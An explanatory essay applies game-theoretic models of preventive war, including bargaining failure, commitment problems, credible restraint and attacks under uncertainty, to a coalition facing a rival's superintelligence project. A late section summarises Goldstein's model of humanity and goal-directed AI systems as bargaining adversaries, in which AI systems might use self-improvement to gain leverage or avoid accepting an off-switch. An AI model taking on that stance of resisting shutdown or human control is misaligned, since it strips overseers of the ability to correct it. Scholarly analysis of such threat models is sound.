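# Would a Powerful Coalition Attack a Rival's Transformative Project Before It Is Finished?

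## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A preventive attack is the use of force to stop another actor from growing stronger later. The best-known modern cases concern nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, before either country had a bomb. Since about 2009, a small group of writers has asked whether artificial intelligence could prompt similar attacks, because a sufficiently capable AI system might upset the balance of power at least as much as the atomic bomb did.

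Suppose a coalition of states holds most of the world's wealth and military power. Its intelligence services learn that a weaker state outside it, the rival, is building a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival's engineers think they need two more years. At present the rival would lose any war with the coalition, and it is not preparing one. Once the system runs, the rival may be able to dictate terms. The coalition's leaders could try to destroy the project now, or they could wait and hope that the engineers fail or that they can live with a stronger rival. They would face the same kind of choice if the rival were building its first nuclear weapon. Both efforts are transformative projects, meaning that finishing them would greatly change who can defeat or coerce whom.

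### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

An attack in this story would be preventive. Jack Levy's *Preventive War* describes prevention as using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power, and summarizes its logic as "better now than later". Pre-emption, in the strict sense, means striking first against an enemy believed to be about to attack. The Royal Australian Air Force likewise distinguishes preventive strikes, which stop an adversary from acquiring a capability, from pre-emptive strikes, which respond to an obvious threat of attack.

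The distinction matters because different things would calm the two fears. A state about to pre-empt might stand down if it saw the enemy's forces return to barracks. That would not reassure the coalition in the story, which worries about what the rival will be able to do in two years. Many writers on AI say "pre-emptive" when they mean preventive. Knowing who moved first does not settle which kind of war it was. In 1914, on Levy's account, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise before them, so that Russia would take the blame.

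Levy reserves the term for open military force and treats covert action as one alternative. A wider definition makes more sense for AI, because sabotaging a rival's computers could serve the same purpose as a bombing raid, and leaders have to weigh the same things before ordering either.

### Power shifts and decisive strategic advantage

The coalition's motive is an expected power shift, which is the change in each side's chance of winning a war once the rival finishes the project. The coalition's chance is p1 today and p2 afterwards. If p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.4, the coalition has a great deal to lose even if the two sides never fight, because what a state can demand in peace depends on how it would fare in war. Leaving aside losses from fighting, something worth 200 to the coalition has an expected value of 180 at p1 and 80 at p2, so the shift lowers its expected value by 100. Game Theory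 101's *Preventive War* describes the declining state as choosing between a damaging but advantageous war today and a less damaging but disadvantageous peace tomorrow.

The coalition can have a motive to attack even if the rival would not overtake it. Levy observes that a limited shift in power can provoke an attack, especially when it takes the rival across a military threshold. The clearest example is acquiring nuclear weapons. He expects larger and more lasting shifts to create stronger pressure for war. A fast shift may also add to the pressure, since it leaves less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement.

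The far end of the scale is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against everyone else and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use nearly this definition and think it far from clear that AI could deliver such a lead. The leader would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to something short of disaster, which would be very hard against a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if AI improved and spread gradually, as industrial technology did, other states could keep up and nobody would get far enough ahead. But Patell and Guest worry that governments might take extreme preventive action against a threat they merely perceive, so a coalition could go to war to prevent an advantage that AI would never have delivered.

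### The simplest test

Assume for the moment that the project is real and that the rival will finish it unless something stops it. Let s be the chance that an attack stops the project, L the coalition's loss if the rival finishes, and K the coalition's cost of attacking, including retaliation. Doing nothing costs the coalition L. Attacking costs K for certain, and with probability 1 − s the attack fails and the coalition suffers L as well. The expected cost of attacking is therefore K + (1 − s)L, and attacking beats doing nothing only if

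K + (1 − s)L < L, which simplifies to **sL > K**.

Suppose L = 100 and K = 20. If s = 0.5, the attack saves 50 in expectation, which is more than the 20 the coalition gives up by attacking, so it should attack. If s = 0.1, the attack saves only 10, so the coalition should not. The break-even chance of success is K/L, or 0.2.

If L rises to 1,000 and K stays the same, an attack with a 3 per cent chance of success passes the test. Leaders convinced that a rival was about to gain permanent mastery could therefore have reason to order an attack that their own generals thought nearly hopeless. If K is as large as L, no attack can pass, because s cannot exceed 1. Bismarck's remark, quoted by Levy, that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death" fits this second case. The coalition may be in that position if its rival already has nuclear weapons.

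The three letters cover much the same factors as the lists analysts give in prose. Levy writes that when a state considers striking an adversary close to a military threshold, the key variables are the probability and cost of the adversary's response, the likelihood that a limited strike will prevent the jump in power, and the time the adversary would need to rebuild. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes a similar list from a study by the American research institute RAND: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival appears. The last of these belongs in L along with the power shift, because a project that strengthens a friendly neighbour does the coalition little harm.

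Rebuilding time can change the answer, though it has no symbol here. A strike that only delays the project saves only part of L. If the delay saves half of L, an attack with s = 0.5 gains 25 instead of 50, which still exceeds the cost of 20. An attack with s = 0.3 gains 15, which is less than the cost, whereas permanent damage would have brought a gain of 30 and justified the attack.

### Credible threats and equilibrium

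The analysis has so far treated the rival as passive, but the rival also makes choices and can do the coalition's calculations as well as the coalition can. Suppose the coalition warns the rival to stop or face an attack. The threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the coalition's interest when the time came. (Patell and Guest, following the game theorist Reinhard Selten, put the same condition on promises.) With s = 0.5 the threat is credible, but with s = 0.1 it is a bluff, and a rival that knows the numbers will ignore it.

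Game theorists predict what both sides will do by looking for an equilibrium, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) defines as a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that the rival values a finished project at 100, would lose 60 if attacked, and gets nothing from quitting, whether or not it is attacked. If s = 0.5, the rival foresees the attack and expects 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 from building, so it never starts. If s = 0.1, it builds undisturbed. A long peace is therefore hard to interpret, because no attack happens in either case, even though the coalition would carry out its threat only in the first.

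Now suppose being attacked reduces the rival's payoff by only 30. At s = 0.5, building is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to the rival. The rival builds, the coalition attacks, and neither side can do better by changing only its own action. An equilibrium can therefore be a poor result for everyone in it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reports such an equilibrium for the United States and China. In its basic model of the race to AI that matches human abilities across the board, cooperation gives the highest growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Credibility is also the main point of dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the claim of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a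 RAND researcher, replies that the threat is not credible.

### What the test leaves out

In the last example, attacking leaves the coalition with an expected loss of 20 + 50 = 70 and the rival with an expected gain of 20. If the coalition instead paid the rival 30 to abandon the project, both would be better off. The test sL > K does not account for such a bargain, or for the possibility that it would fail because one side might not keep its word after power had shifted.

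The comparison leaves out a buyout and several other options. The coalition could race, using its larger resources to finish its own project first. It could also ask to join the rival's project and share the results. Levy lists arming, finding allies and reviving the economy among the substitutes for preventive war, and he expects a state with good substitutes to feel less pressure to attack. An attack is therefore rational only if it passes the test and also beats the best alternative, and a coalition with most of the world's resources has the resources to pursue more alternatives than most attackers could.

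The test also assumes that the coalition knows what the suspected project is. The project may be a bluff, a failure or an ordinary commercial data centre, and a coalition that attacks incurs K whether or not there was anything to destroy. The test treats the coalition as one decision-maker with one L and one K, but real members differ on both. Levy notes that a rising power may threaten a state's allies more than the state itself. The member nearest the rival may also suffer most of the retaliation for an attack that protects every member.

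### Where the question came from

Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong introduced much of this reasoning to the discussion of AI. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) discusses a dispute between people who wanted regulation to slow AI down and people who thought competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, as they said it had defeated nuclear counter-proliferation. The paper examines how far the nuclear comparison holds. In a 2011 extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong argue that the comparison fails because a small lead could matter much more in AI. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the later ones still gained a deterrent. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors at an accelerating rate, could turn a lead of a few months into one of many technological generations. They think a gap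 that large might let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.

Shulman and Armstrong also note that other states can punish a country after it breaks a nuclear arms treaty, whereas a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand any later sanction. If that is right, an attack would have to come before the project is finished. They do not recommend force. They conclude that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find such control harder to arrange because AI research needs only skilled people and computers and is difficult to inspect. Their later paper with Nick Bostrom, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models a race in which teams can neglect safety in order to win but cannot attack one another.

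Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, comes closer to the coalition's problem, though only in passing. He calls building AI "the ultimate arms race" because he thinks whoever builds the first one can take over the world. In a section on nanotechnology, he suggests that the leading power in nanoweapons would have an incentive to attack everyone else "before the tables turned". This is a preventive motive that includes L but not K. His remedies are stronger international institutions, better verification and treaties that states can enforce. He also reports that the philosopher David Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI. They thought it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. They were thinking of a race, and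 nobody in the anecdote proposes attacking the foreign power.

Tomasik worried that publicising all this might lead governments to take the race seriously and start it sooner. Twelve years later, Clark drew a similar dilemma from the RAND study, which found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe advanced AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Persuading a government that AI is powerful raises its estimate of L.

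### Would it be rational, would it happen, would it work

Discussions of preventive attack tend not to separate these three questions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not work, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The first reason concerns what leaders will believe and hence what will happen, the second whether an attack would work, and the third mostly how much harm the attacker would risk and hence whether attacking would be rational. Rendall et al. add that a state might still accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion.

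Formal theory and models of the AI race can help assess whether an attack would be rational for given values of s, L and K, but they can't be used to find those values.

Whether an attack would happen depends partly on psychology and politics. Levy notes that elected leaders face the consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors, which discourages attack. But people who expect to lose tend to accept larger risks, which encourages it, and he cites Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an example. Experiments and wargames can probe such tendencies. The historical record shows how real governments decided, provided that it includes cases in which they held back, as the United States did over the Soviet and Chinese bombs. AI has no such record, so expert judgement fills some of the gap. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race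 for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge war unlikely in absolute terms, but think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. They reason from three scenarios, so their judgement depends on how realistic those scenarios are.

The evidence on whether an attack would work comes from the results of past attacks on weapons programmes and from technical assessments of how an AI project could be damaged and how fast it could recover. The success rate of past attacks probably overstates s for a project that everyone has so far thought too difficult or too dangerous to attack, because governments mostly attack targets they expect to destroy.

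## Why bargaining can fail when power is about to shift

A war over the project would destroy things that both the coalition and the rival value. Both would be better off dividing what they have roughly as a war would divide it, without fighting. According to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), the central puzzle about war between rational leaders is why they fight when such a deal is possible.

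In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them. Both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30. The same holds when one side is much stronger. If the coalition would win nine times out of ten, war is worth $70 to the coalition and −$10 to the rival, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the coalition more than $70.

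Fearon therefore finds the usual account of preventive war incomplete. It explains why a declining state might want to fight now, but not why the rising state, which is still weak and has good reason to avoid a war, fails to prevent one by offering concessions. The test sL > K doesn't explain this either.

### Why deals fail

Bargaining can fail because leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and they often gain by lying about it. Just before the Russo-Japanese War in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. No settlement could satisfy both sides given those estimates. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and revealing the war plan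 would have ruined it. A secret project raises the same problem, and the coalition may not even know whether the project exists. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance still decides whether a particular crisis ends in fighting.

Bargaining might also fail because the two sides cannot divide the prize. A decisive strategic advantage looks like such a prize, since two states cannot each dominate the other. Fearon accepts this explanation in principle but doubts that it matters much in practice. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, rejects it altogether. The two sides could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots, with each side's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. But the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

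That is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war. By the summer of 1939, British leaders understood Hitler's aims better than they had a year earlier, and they were less willing to settle with him. A coalition might respond to good intelligence in the same way. If its spies confirmed that the rival's project was real and nearly finished, the coalition would be less uncertain but more likely to attack.

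On Fearon's account, the declining state in this kind of preventive war fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. Russia in 1914 might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not press too hard in the Balkans. But Austria would have had to tolerate more pressure from a stronger Russia, and Russian leaders would have been tempted to apply it, whatever they had intended when they made the promise. Fearon does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and their fear of its growth made them more willing to risk that it would not.

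### The condition for an attack

Suppose the coalition and the rival divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Each side values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ = 0.9. The coalition would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The winner keeps the prize for good, and the fighting reduces each side's payoff by d in every period from then on, whether it wins or loses.

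If the coalition attacks now, it can expect

(p1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it holds back, the most the rival can give it in the present period is the entire prize, worth 1. From the next period on, the rival will concede only as much as the coalition could then get by fighting, which is p2 − d. The rival may promise more today, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. Peace is therefore worth at most

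1 + δ(p2 − d)/(1 − δ).

The coalition attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

**p1 − δp2 > (1 − δ)(1 + d)**.

This is Fearon's condition for preventive war, rewritten in terms of the coalition's chances and with the cost of war spread over time.

If δ = 0.9, d = 0.2 and p1 = 0.9, attacking now is worth 0.7/0.1 = 7 to the coalition. If the project would cut the coalition's chance of winning to 0.4, peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. To make peace worth as much as war, the rival would have to hand over 5.2 in the present period, more than five times the total available in that period. The rival would be willing to hand over that much across the following decades, but nobody can force it to do so.

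A far smaller shift is enough to cause an attack. Rearranging the condition, the smallest shift that triggers one is

(1 − δ)(1 + d − p1)/δ,

which comes to about 0.03 when p1 = 0.9 and about 0.08 when p1 = 0.5. A coalition certain to win nine wars out of ten would fight to avoid winning only 86 out of 100.

The stronger coalition is easier to provoke because the rival has little left to offer it. With p1 = 0.9, war is worth 0.7 per period to the coalition, so a rival that hands over the entire prize today gives it only 0.3 more than it could take by force. With p1 = 0.5, war is worth 0.3 per period and the rival can add 0.7. In both cases, a lasting fall of 0.01 in the coalition's chance of victory reduces the future concessions it receives by 0.09. A concession of 0.3 today can therefore offset a fall of about 0.03, and one of 0.7 can offset a fall of about 0.08.

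### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The cost of war has surprisingly little effect in this calculation. If d doubles to 0.4, the shift in power needed to trigger an attack by the stronger coalition rises only from 0.03 to 0.06. A coalition that waits gets p2 − d in every later period, because the rival knows how much the coalition dislikes war and offers it that much less. Peace therefore spares the coalition the cost of war only in the first period. However, the rival cannot push the coalition's share below zero, so a high enough cost does prevent an attack. Once p1 − d is no more than 1 − δ, a single period's concession is worth at least as much as war, and no shift can trigger an attack. With p1 = 0.9 and δ = 0.9, that happens when d reaches 0.8, which a rival with a large nuclear arsenal could well impose.

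The results depend most on the assumption that the rival keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's version of the model gives the saving to the declining side instead. It also defines the cost of war slightly differently, with the winner receiving 1 − d of the prize in each period and the loser nothing. Using this cost alone barely changes the results, but they change a great deal depending on who keeps the saving. The table gives the smallest shift in power that triggers an attack under Powell's form of the cost, again with δ = 0.9 and d = 0.2.

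| Who keeps the saving from later peace | p1 = 0.9 | p1 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps all of it | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The two sides split it equally | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| The coalition keeps all of it | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The cost of war also matters much more in the bottom row. Doubling d there raises the stronger coalition's trigger from 0.29 to 0.75, and the evenly matched coalition then never attacks. Powell proves a similar result for disputes in which the concessions themselves change the balance of power. A sudden jump of any size can lead patient states to war if the rising side has all the bargaining power, but the jump must exceed d/(1 − d), or 0.25 in this example, if the declining side has it.

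The right row depends on the project. If the rival built a first, crude nuclear weapon, the coalition would still have its allies, its trade and most of its army, so it could bargain hard. It could bargain even better if it could commit in advance to fight over any demand beyond a certain limit. Fearon observes that a declining state able to do this would not need a preventive war, because its position would not decline. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate terms, but the choice of row hardly matters in that case, because a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 exceeds every figure in the table. The prediction of an attack is therefore robust for projects that would overturn the balance of power but fragile for those that would only shift it.

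In every row, a smaller shift in power is enough to make the stronger coalition attack, but the gap is only about 0.04 and disappears as δ approaches 1. Strong coalitions may well attack more readily than equally matched ones, though that has to be checked against the historical record. If they do, a more likely reason than this gap is that they lose less in a war.

The weight on the future has a larger effect. With δ = 0.5 and the original form of the cost, the shift needed to trigger an attack rises to 0.3 for the stronger coalition. An evenly matched coalition would need a shift of 0.7, which is more than its whole chance of winning, so it would never attack. Leaders who care mainly about the next year or two will accept a concession now. The model also lets the rival hand over the entire prize, but no government could survive giving away everything its country has. If the rival can raise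 the coalition's share to only 0.7 today, it can offer a coalition with p1 = 0.9 no more than that coalition could get from war, and any shift at all leads to an attack.

Finally, the derivation assumes a war that settles the matter for good, whereas the coalition in this story may only want to wreck a laboratory. The earlier letters suit that case better. Let B be the most the rival can hand over before it finishes the project. If the coalition accepts, it receives B and later loses L. If it attacks, it expects to lose K + (1 − s)L. So it attacks when

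sL > K + B.

With L = 100, K = 20 and s = 0.5, the rival must pay the coalition at least 30 up front. The payment of 30 in the previous section was for abandoning the project, whereas here the money has to compensate the coalition for letting the project continue. If the rival could dismantle the project and the coalition could verify it, L would be zero and the coalition would have no reason to attack.

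### An attack with no shift in power

Powell also describes a route to war that needs no change in relative strength. Most bargaining models include the losses from fighting but not the spending on weapons that keeps the peace. A state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily every year may prefer to fight one war and end that spending. For very patient states, at least one side will want to fight if the share of resources that war destroys is smaller than the share the two sides together must spend on deterrence. If war destroys a fifth of resources (d = 0.2), this condition is met when deterrence takes more than a fifth.

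In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to maintain its deterrent indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship. He did not doubt that deterrence would work. The same reasoning applies to a coalition that decides to stay ahead of a rival's AI project instead of attacking it. The yearly cost of the race may be small at first but grow large by the tenth year, and a coalition that rejected an attack at the start might reconsider.

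### Slowing the shift

A loss of power that would cause an attack if it came all at once may not cause one if it happens in small steps. If the fall from 0.9 to 0.4 in the earlier example is spread evenly over sixteen periods, and the rival keeps all the savings from peace, each step is about 0.031, just under the trigger of 0.033. The trigger also rises as the coalition weakens, so the later steps are safer than the first. In each period the rival can compensate the coalition for that period's loss, so fighting is never the coalition's better choice.

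Powell reports a version of this result from Fearon's later work on disputes over territory that makes its holder stronger. If small concessions change the odds of victory only slightly, the two states never fight, and the weakening side gives way a little at a time. The coalition could therefore lose most of what it has without ever having a good moment to resist.

Postponing the shift is different from slowing it, and helps only if someone uses the extra time, for instance to build defences that raise p2. Suppose the rival will finish in five years instead of one, and the coalition stays just as strong in the meantime. The coalition can collect concessions for four years, but in the fifth it faces the original choice.

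The shift in power from a transformative project is also hard to spread over many rounds of bargaining, and the change per round is what matters. A nuclear project shifts power abruptly, when the state gets a working bomb. An AI project might advance through many small improvements, but if an intelligence explosion packed them into a few months, governments would have no time to negotiate a concession for each.

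### Sharing the project

The rival could also preserve the balance of power by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to do this, because it may avoid being attacked. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, and sometimes did. Similarly, a rival building an advanced AI system might give the coalition access to it. The arrangement could be somewhat unequal as long as it kept the coalition's loss of power below the trigger, which could be 0.03 or 0.29 depending on how the two sides bargain afterwards.

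If the rival hands over its whole project to avoid an attack, it strengthens a coalition that already holds most of the world's resources and gives up the one thing that would have protected it. The coalition can then make further demands. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because its leaders did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries fought a war that, on Fearon's reading, both clearly wished to avoid.

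Partial sharing avoids this danger, but the coalition would need proof that the system it received was as good as the one the rival kept. Patell and Guest discuss a proposal to build controls into AI chips so that countries could verifiably hold back certain capabilities and preserve a rough balance between them. The engineers behind the proposal think the technology might still take several years to develop. The controls would also have to cover every important chip, because a hidden data centre could restore the advantage the agreement was meant to remove.

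### Credible restraint

The rival might instead keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint, and by abuse they mean using powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They consider a case in which the United States is the builder and its adversaries might attack, but the reasoning works equally well for any builder that has to reassure stronger neighbours.

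Two things make such a promise hard to believe. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that penalties that would deter the builder today may no longer do so once it is far richer and stronger. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that the builder's intentions may change. Its present leaders may be sincere, but others will replace them, or they may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

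A builder can try to prove its sincerity by accepting a loss. In Patell and Guest's model, the builder is either restrained or aggressive, and the other state cannot tell which. The builder sends a signal, and the other state decides whether to attack. If it does not attack, the builder acquires its advantage and chooses whether to use it. A loss that the builder bears whatever it does later does not help the other state tell the two types apart, whether the loss comes at the outset or in instalments. An aggressive builder has more to gain from finishing, so it wants to avoid an attack at least as much as a restrained one does. It will therefore accept the same loss and wait until it has finished to act aggressively.

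Penalties that depend on later behaviour are more promising. The builder can make a public pledge that would disgrace it if broken, or deposit something valuable that it forfeits if it misbehaves. In the basic model, the other state still cannot tell from these measures which kind of builder it is facing, because both kinds adopt them. The measures work by making abuse unprofitable, so the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from domination.

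The prospect of disgrace is unlikely to be enough to make the builder keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them. The builder could more easily increase what it stands to lose by putting up a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that it could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the builder broke its word. But a state transformed by AI might soon consider the chips a minor loss, or use its new military power to take them back.

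In the type shift problem, suppose the other state would lose K = 20 by attacking and L = 100 from abuse. If it expects a currently restrained builder to turn aggressive with a probability above K/L, or 0.2, it will attack even though it believes the builder is sincere today. This calculation assumes the attack would succeed, so K/L is the break-even probability of abuse rather than of a successful attack, as it was in the previous section. The threshold applies only if the penalty would fail to restrain the builder after it had changed. A penalty larger than anything a future government could gain would make its intentions irrelevant, but nobody can know in advance how much a future government will want to dominate.

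Patell and Guest therefore consider removing the option of abuse through what they call foreclosure guarantees. The builder could ensure that its AI systems lack the abilities needed to dominate other states, or that they refuse to use those abilities even when their operators ask. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Foreign inspectors would have to establish that the systems they had seen could not or would not help, and that no others existed. A system that passed every test might still invent a technology that people could turn into a weapon, or help design a successor without the same limits. Locking the limits in across generations of systems would also be dangerous, because the builder might be unable to correct a mistake in them.

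Similar guarantees might apply to weapons. An "active shield" could fire only in response to an attack, so its owner could not use it to start a war. But it would have to identify who had attacked whom, and both sides would have a motive to deceive it. A weapon that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace would have a simpler task, since it would only have to detect its own location. Patell and Guest also discuss devices that would disable some of a state's own military or financial systems if it struck first. They compare these to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious violation unless the Security Council voted otherwise. These proposals are far from anything governments now consider, and Patell and Guest see no sign that the United States would agree to them.

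Their case for restraint rests on uncertainty. The other state may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the builder will get one, or that the builder would abuse it. Suppose it puts these probabilities at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives a 0.2 chance of abuse, so if attacking is worthwhile above 0.15, the state attacks. Measures that halve the last probability lower the chance of abuse to 0.1, and the state holds back. No measure has to be convincing on its own. Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for AI systems, or requiring the legislature to approve a first strike, might each help a little. The reassurance also has to last only until others catch up.

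This is a reasonable argument for modest measures, but it weakens as the project nears completion, when the danger is greatest. The first two probabilities then rise towards 1, and the outcome depends almost entirely on what the other state thinks of the builder's intentions. Some of the measures could also backfire. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for weapons derived from AI might lead a nervous adversary to expect such weapons.

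### Humans and AI systems as the two sides

The bargaining model can apply even when neither side is a state. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies it to a conflict between humanity and AI systems that have their own goals and roughly human levels of power. Humanity, like the coalition, is the stronger party in decline. The AI systems could expect to improve as developers gave them more data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps, and faster still if they began to improve themselves. Any division of resources the two sides agreed on today would reflect a balance of power that both expected to change.

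Goldstein points out that some of the most natural compromises would shift power. If humans allowed AI systems a limited right to improve themselves, the systems could use their added strength to demand more. If the systems accepted an off-switch, they would lose the means to resist later demands. Finland faced the same problem when the Soviet Union demanded some of its islands. Private information would probably also make agreement harder, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and neither side could judge its chances from an earlier war.

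One of his remedies is to cap the growth of AI capabilities, including by banning self-improvement, which is another way to slow the shift in power. Humanity could impose such a cap more easily than a coalition could impose one on a foreign project, as long as people still controlled the chips, the data and the decision to train a stronger system. Competing developers would still have to agree on the cap, and each would worry that the others were breaking it.

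## Attacking a project that may not exist

Bargaining can fail even when both sides know exactly what the rival is building, but often the coalition does not know. It may have only satellite pictures, intercepted messages and the word of a defector, so it could attack a laboratory that was doing nothing dangerous or leave a real project alone.

### How sure the coalition has to be

Let π be the probability the coalition assigns to the project being real and dangerous. An attack saves sL only if there is something to destroy, but it costs K either way. The coalition should therefore attack only if πsL > K, or

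**π > K/(sL)**.

With K = 20, L = 100 and s = 0.5, the coalition attacks if the probability that a suspected project is real exceeds 0.4. Suppose that one suspected project in ten is real, and that a warning sign, such as unusual purchases of equipment, appears in 80 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of false ones. Among 100 suspected projects, 8 of the 10 real ones and 9 of the 90 false ones show the sign. A suspected project that shows it is therefore real with probability 8/17, or about 0.47. This exceeds the threshold, so the coalition attacks, although about 53 per cent of such attacks target projects that do not exist.

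These attacks still pass the test, since each gains 0.47 × 50 − 20 = 3.5 on average. If s falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.67 and the coalition holds back. A coalition with a poor chance of success therefore needs better evidence. If s stays at 0.5 and L rises to 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.04. The coalition would then attack every suspect without waiting for a sign of a project, and nine in ten attacks would target a project that does not exist.

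A mistaken attack may harm the attacker more than a justified one, because the victim can show the world that it had no project. If the extra harm is 20, the threshold at s = 0.5 rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and the warning sign no longer justifies an attack.

The coalition also has to estimate π. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective. Two analysts could agree entirely about the warning sign and still disagree about whether to attack. An analyst who thought at the outset that a tenth of suspects were real would now put the probability that this project is real at 0.47, while one who started from a twentieth would put it at 0.30.

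### A rival that can hide

The one-in-ten figure can change, because the rival's decision whether to build depends on what it expects the coalition to do. Debs and Monteiro model the rival's decision and the coalition's together in *Known Unknowns* (2014).

The rival moves first and decides whether to pay k to start the project. If it does, the coalition sees proof with probability p. There are no false alarms in this model. The coalition then either attacks or offers a division of the disputed prize, which the rival accepts or refuses. In the second period, a rival that built the project and was not attacked has its weapon, and the two sides divide the prize again to reflect its new strength.

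Let G be the present value of what a finished project would transfer from the coalition to the rival, and let C be the two sides' combined losses from war. The coalition counts all of C as its own loss because it makes the offers and would keep everything saved by avoiding war. An attack always stops the project. There are four possible outcomes.

- If G is no more than k, the project is not worth its price and the rival does not build.
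- If G is more than k but no more than C, the rival builds and the coalition tolerates it, because a war would cost more than the project.
- If G is more than both k and C, but (1 − p)G is no more than k, the rival does not build. The coalition would attack on seeing proof, and the rival's chance of escaping notice is too small to justify the expense.
- If G is more than C and (1 − p)G is more than k, the rival sometimes builds and the coalition sometimes attacks without proof.

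In the last case, neither side can be fully predictable. If the rival always built, the coalition would always attack, and building would waste money. If the rival never built, the coalition would have no reason to attack without proof, so the rival could gain by building in secret. In equilibrium, the rival builds with probability C/(pC + (1 − p)G). The coalition always attacks when it sees proof, and otherwise attacks with probability 1 − k/((1 − p)G). Governments do not make such decisions at random, but each may be unsure enough of what the other will do that the result looks much the same.

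The table applies these formulas to G = 50, C = 20 and k = 10.

| Chance of detecting a real project (p) | Rival builds | Coalition attacks | Share of attacks that hit nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 71% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | – |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection makes war less likely and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken. But the rival builds more often as detection improves, until p reaches 0.8, when the rival stops building. A coalition that is better at finding projects is more reassured when it finds none, and the rival exploits this by building just often enough to leave the coalition undecided about attacking. In the first three rows, the probability that the rival is building when the coalition has seen no proof is therefore always C/G, or 0.4. This is the same threshold as in the simple test, where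 sL was also 50 and K was 20.

In a longer version of the model, an attack only delays the project, and the rival can try again. The value of the attack then depends heavily on how long the delay lasts. Suppose δ = 0.9 and war destroys a fifth of one period's prize. An attack that delays the project by one period is worthwhile only if the finished project would shift more than about 0.12 of the prize in each period. If the delay is ten periods, a shift of about 0.03 is enough.

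When attacks are more effective, a larger share of wars are also mistaken. The rival builds less often because it has more to lose, but the coalition attacks without proof as often as before, so more of those attacks are against a rival that has no project.

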